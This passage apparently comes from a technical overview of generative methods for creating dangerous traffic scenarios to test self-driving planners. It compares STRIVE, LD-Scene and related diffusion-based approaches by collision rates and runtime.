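Tuning the rule-based planner on the generated scenes cut its collision rate on new generated scenes from 68.6 to 51.4 per cent, but raised its rate on ordinary scenes from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent, because the new settings made it drive too aggressively. A second group of settings, used only when a learned detector predicted danger, cut the rate on generated scenes from 68.6 to 54.3 per cent and left the rate on ordinary scenes at 4.6 per cent. Some crashes happened with every setting, mostly because the planner couldn't change lanes.

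### Newer traffic generators

Latent search is a minority approach in driving tests. In *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 studies and found that 36 per cent used language models, 31 per cent diffusion models and 18 per cent GANs. Autoencoders were much rarer. Of the 25 studies that generate dangerous scenarios, three rely mainly on an autoencoder, including STRIVE, and another three use a latent diffusion model trained for the task.

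Some newer methods use diffusion to steer the latent vectors. *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the design of STRIVE's encoder and decoder but generates the latent vectors with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, the program decodes the vectors into paths and adjusts the vectors to bring the paths closer to a collision. A language model writes the code for the collision objective from a plain-language request, such as one for a crash during high-speed overtaking. The table compares *LD-Scene* with STRIVE on a rule-based planner.

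| | STRIVE | LD-Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking vehicle hits the tested car | 22.7% | 40.8% |
| Attacking vehicle leaves the road | 18.9% | 12.5% |
| Attacking vehicle hits a third vehicle | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| Seconds per scenario | 610 | 229 |

LD-Scene causes more crashes in less time, but its attacking vehicles also hit vehicles other than the one being tested about five times as often. Peng and colleagues didn't measure how many of the crashes the planner could have avoided, so the gain in usable tests is unknown.

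Other methods change the starting scene as well as the movements. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) trains a latent diffusion model to insert an attacking vehicle into a given scene. Recorded traffic has no labelled attackers, so training treats a randomly chosen vehicle as the attacker.

Counting collisions by fault gives a stricter failure criterion. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) does this for several simple planners, including one that always drives at constant speed. In recorded traffic, that planner caused a collision in 8.0 per cent of scenes and was in a collision it did not cause in 10.4 per cent. In generated traffic, the figures were 17.3 and 6.3 per cent. The rate of collisions it caused more than doubled, but the total rose only from about 18 to 24 per cent, so the total alone would not have shown how much more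 often the planner was at fault.
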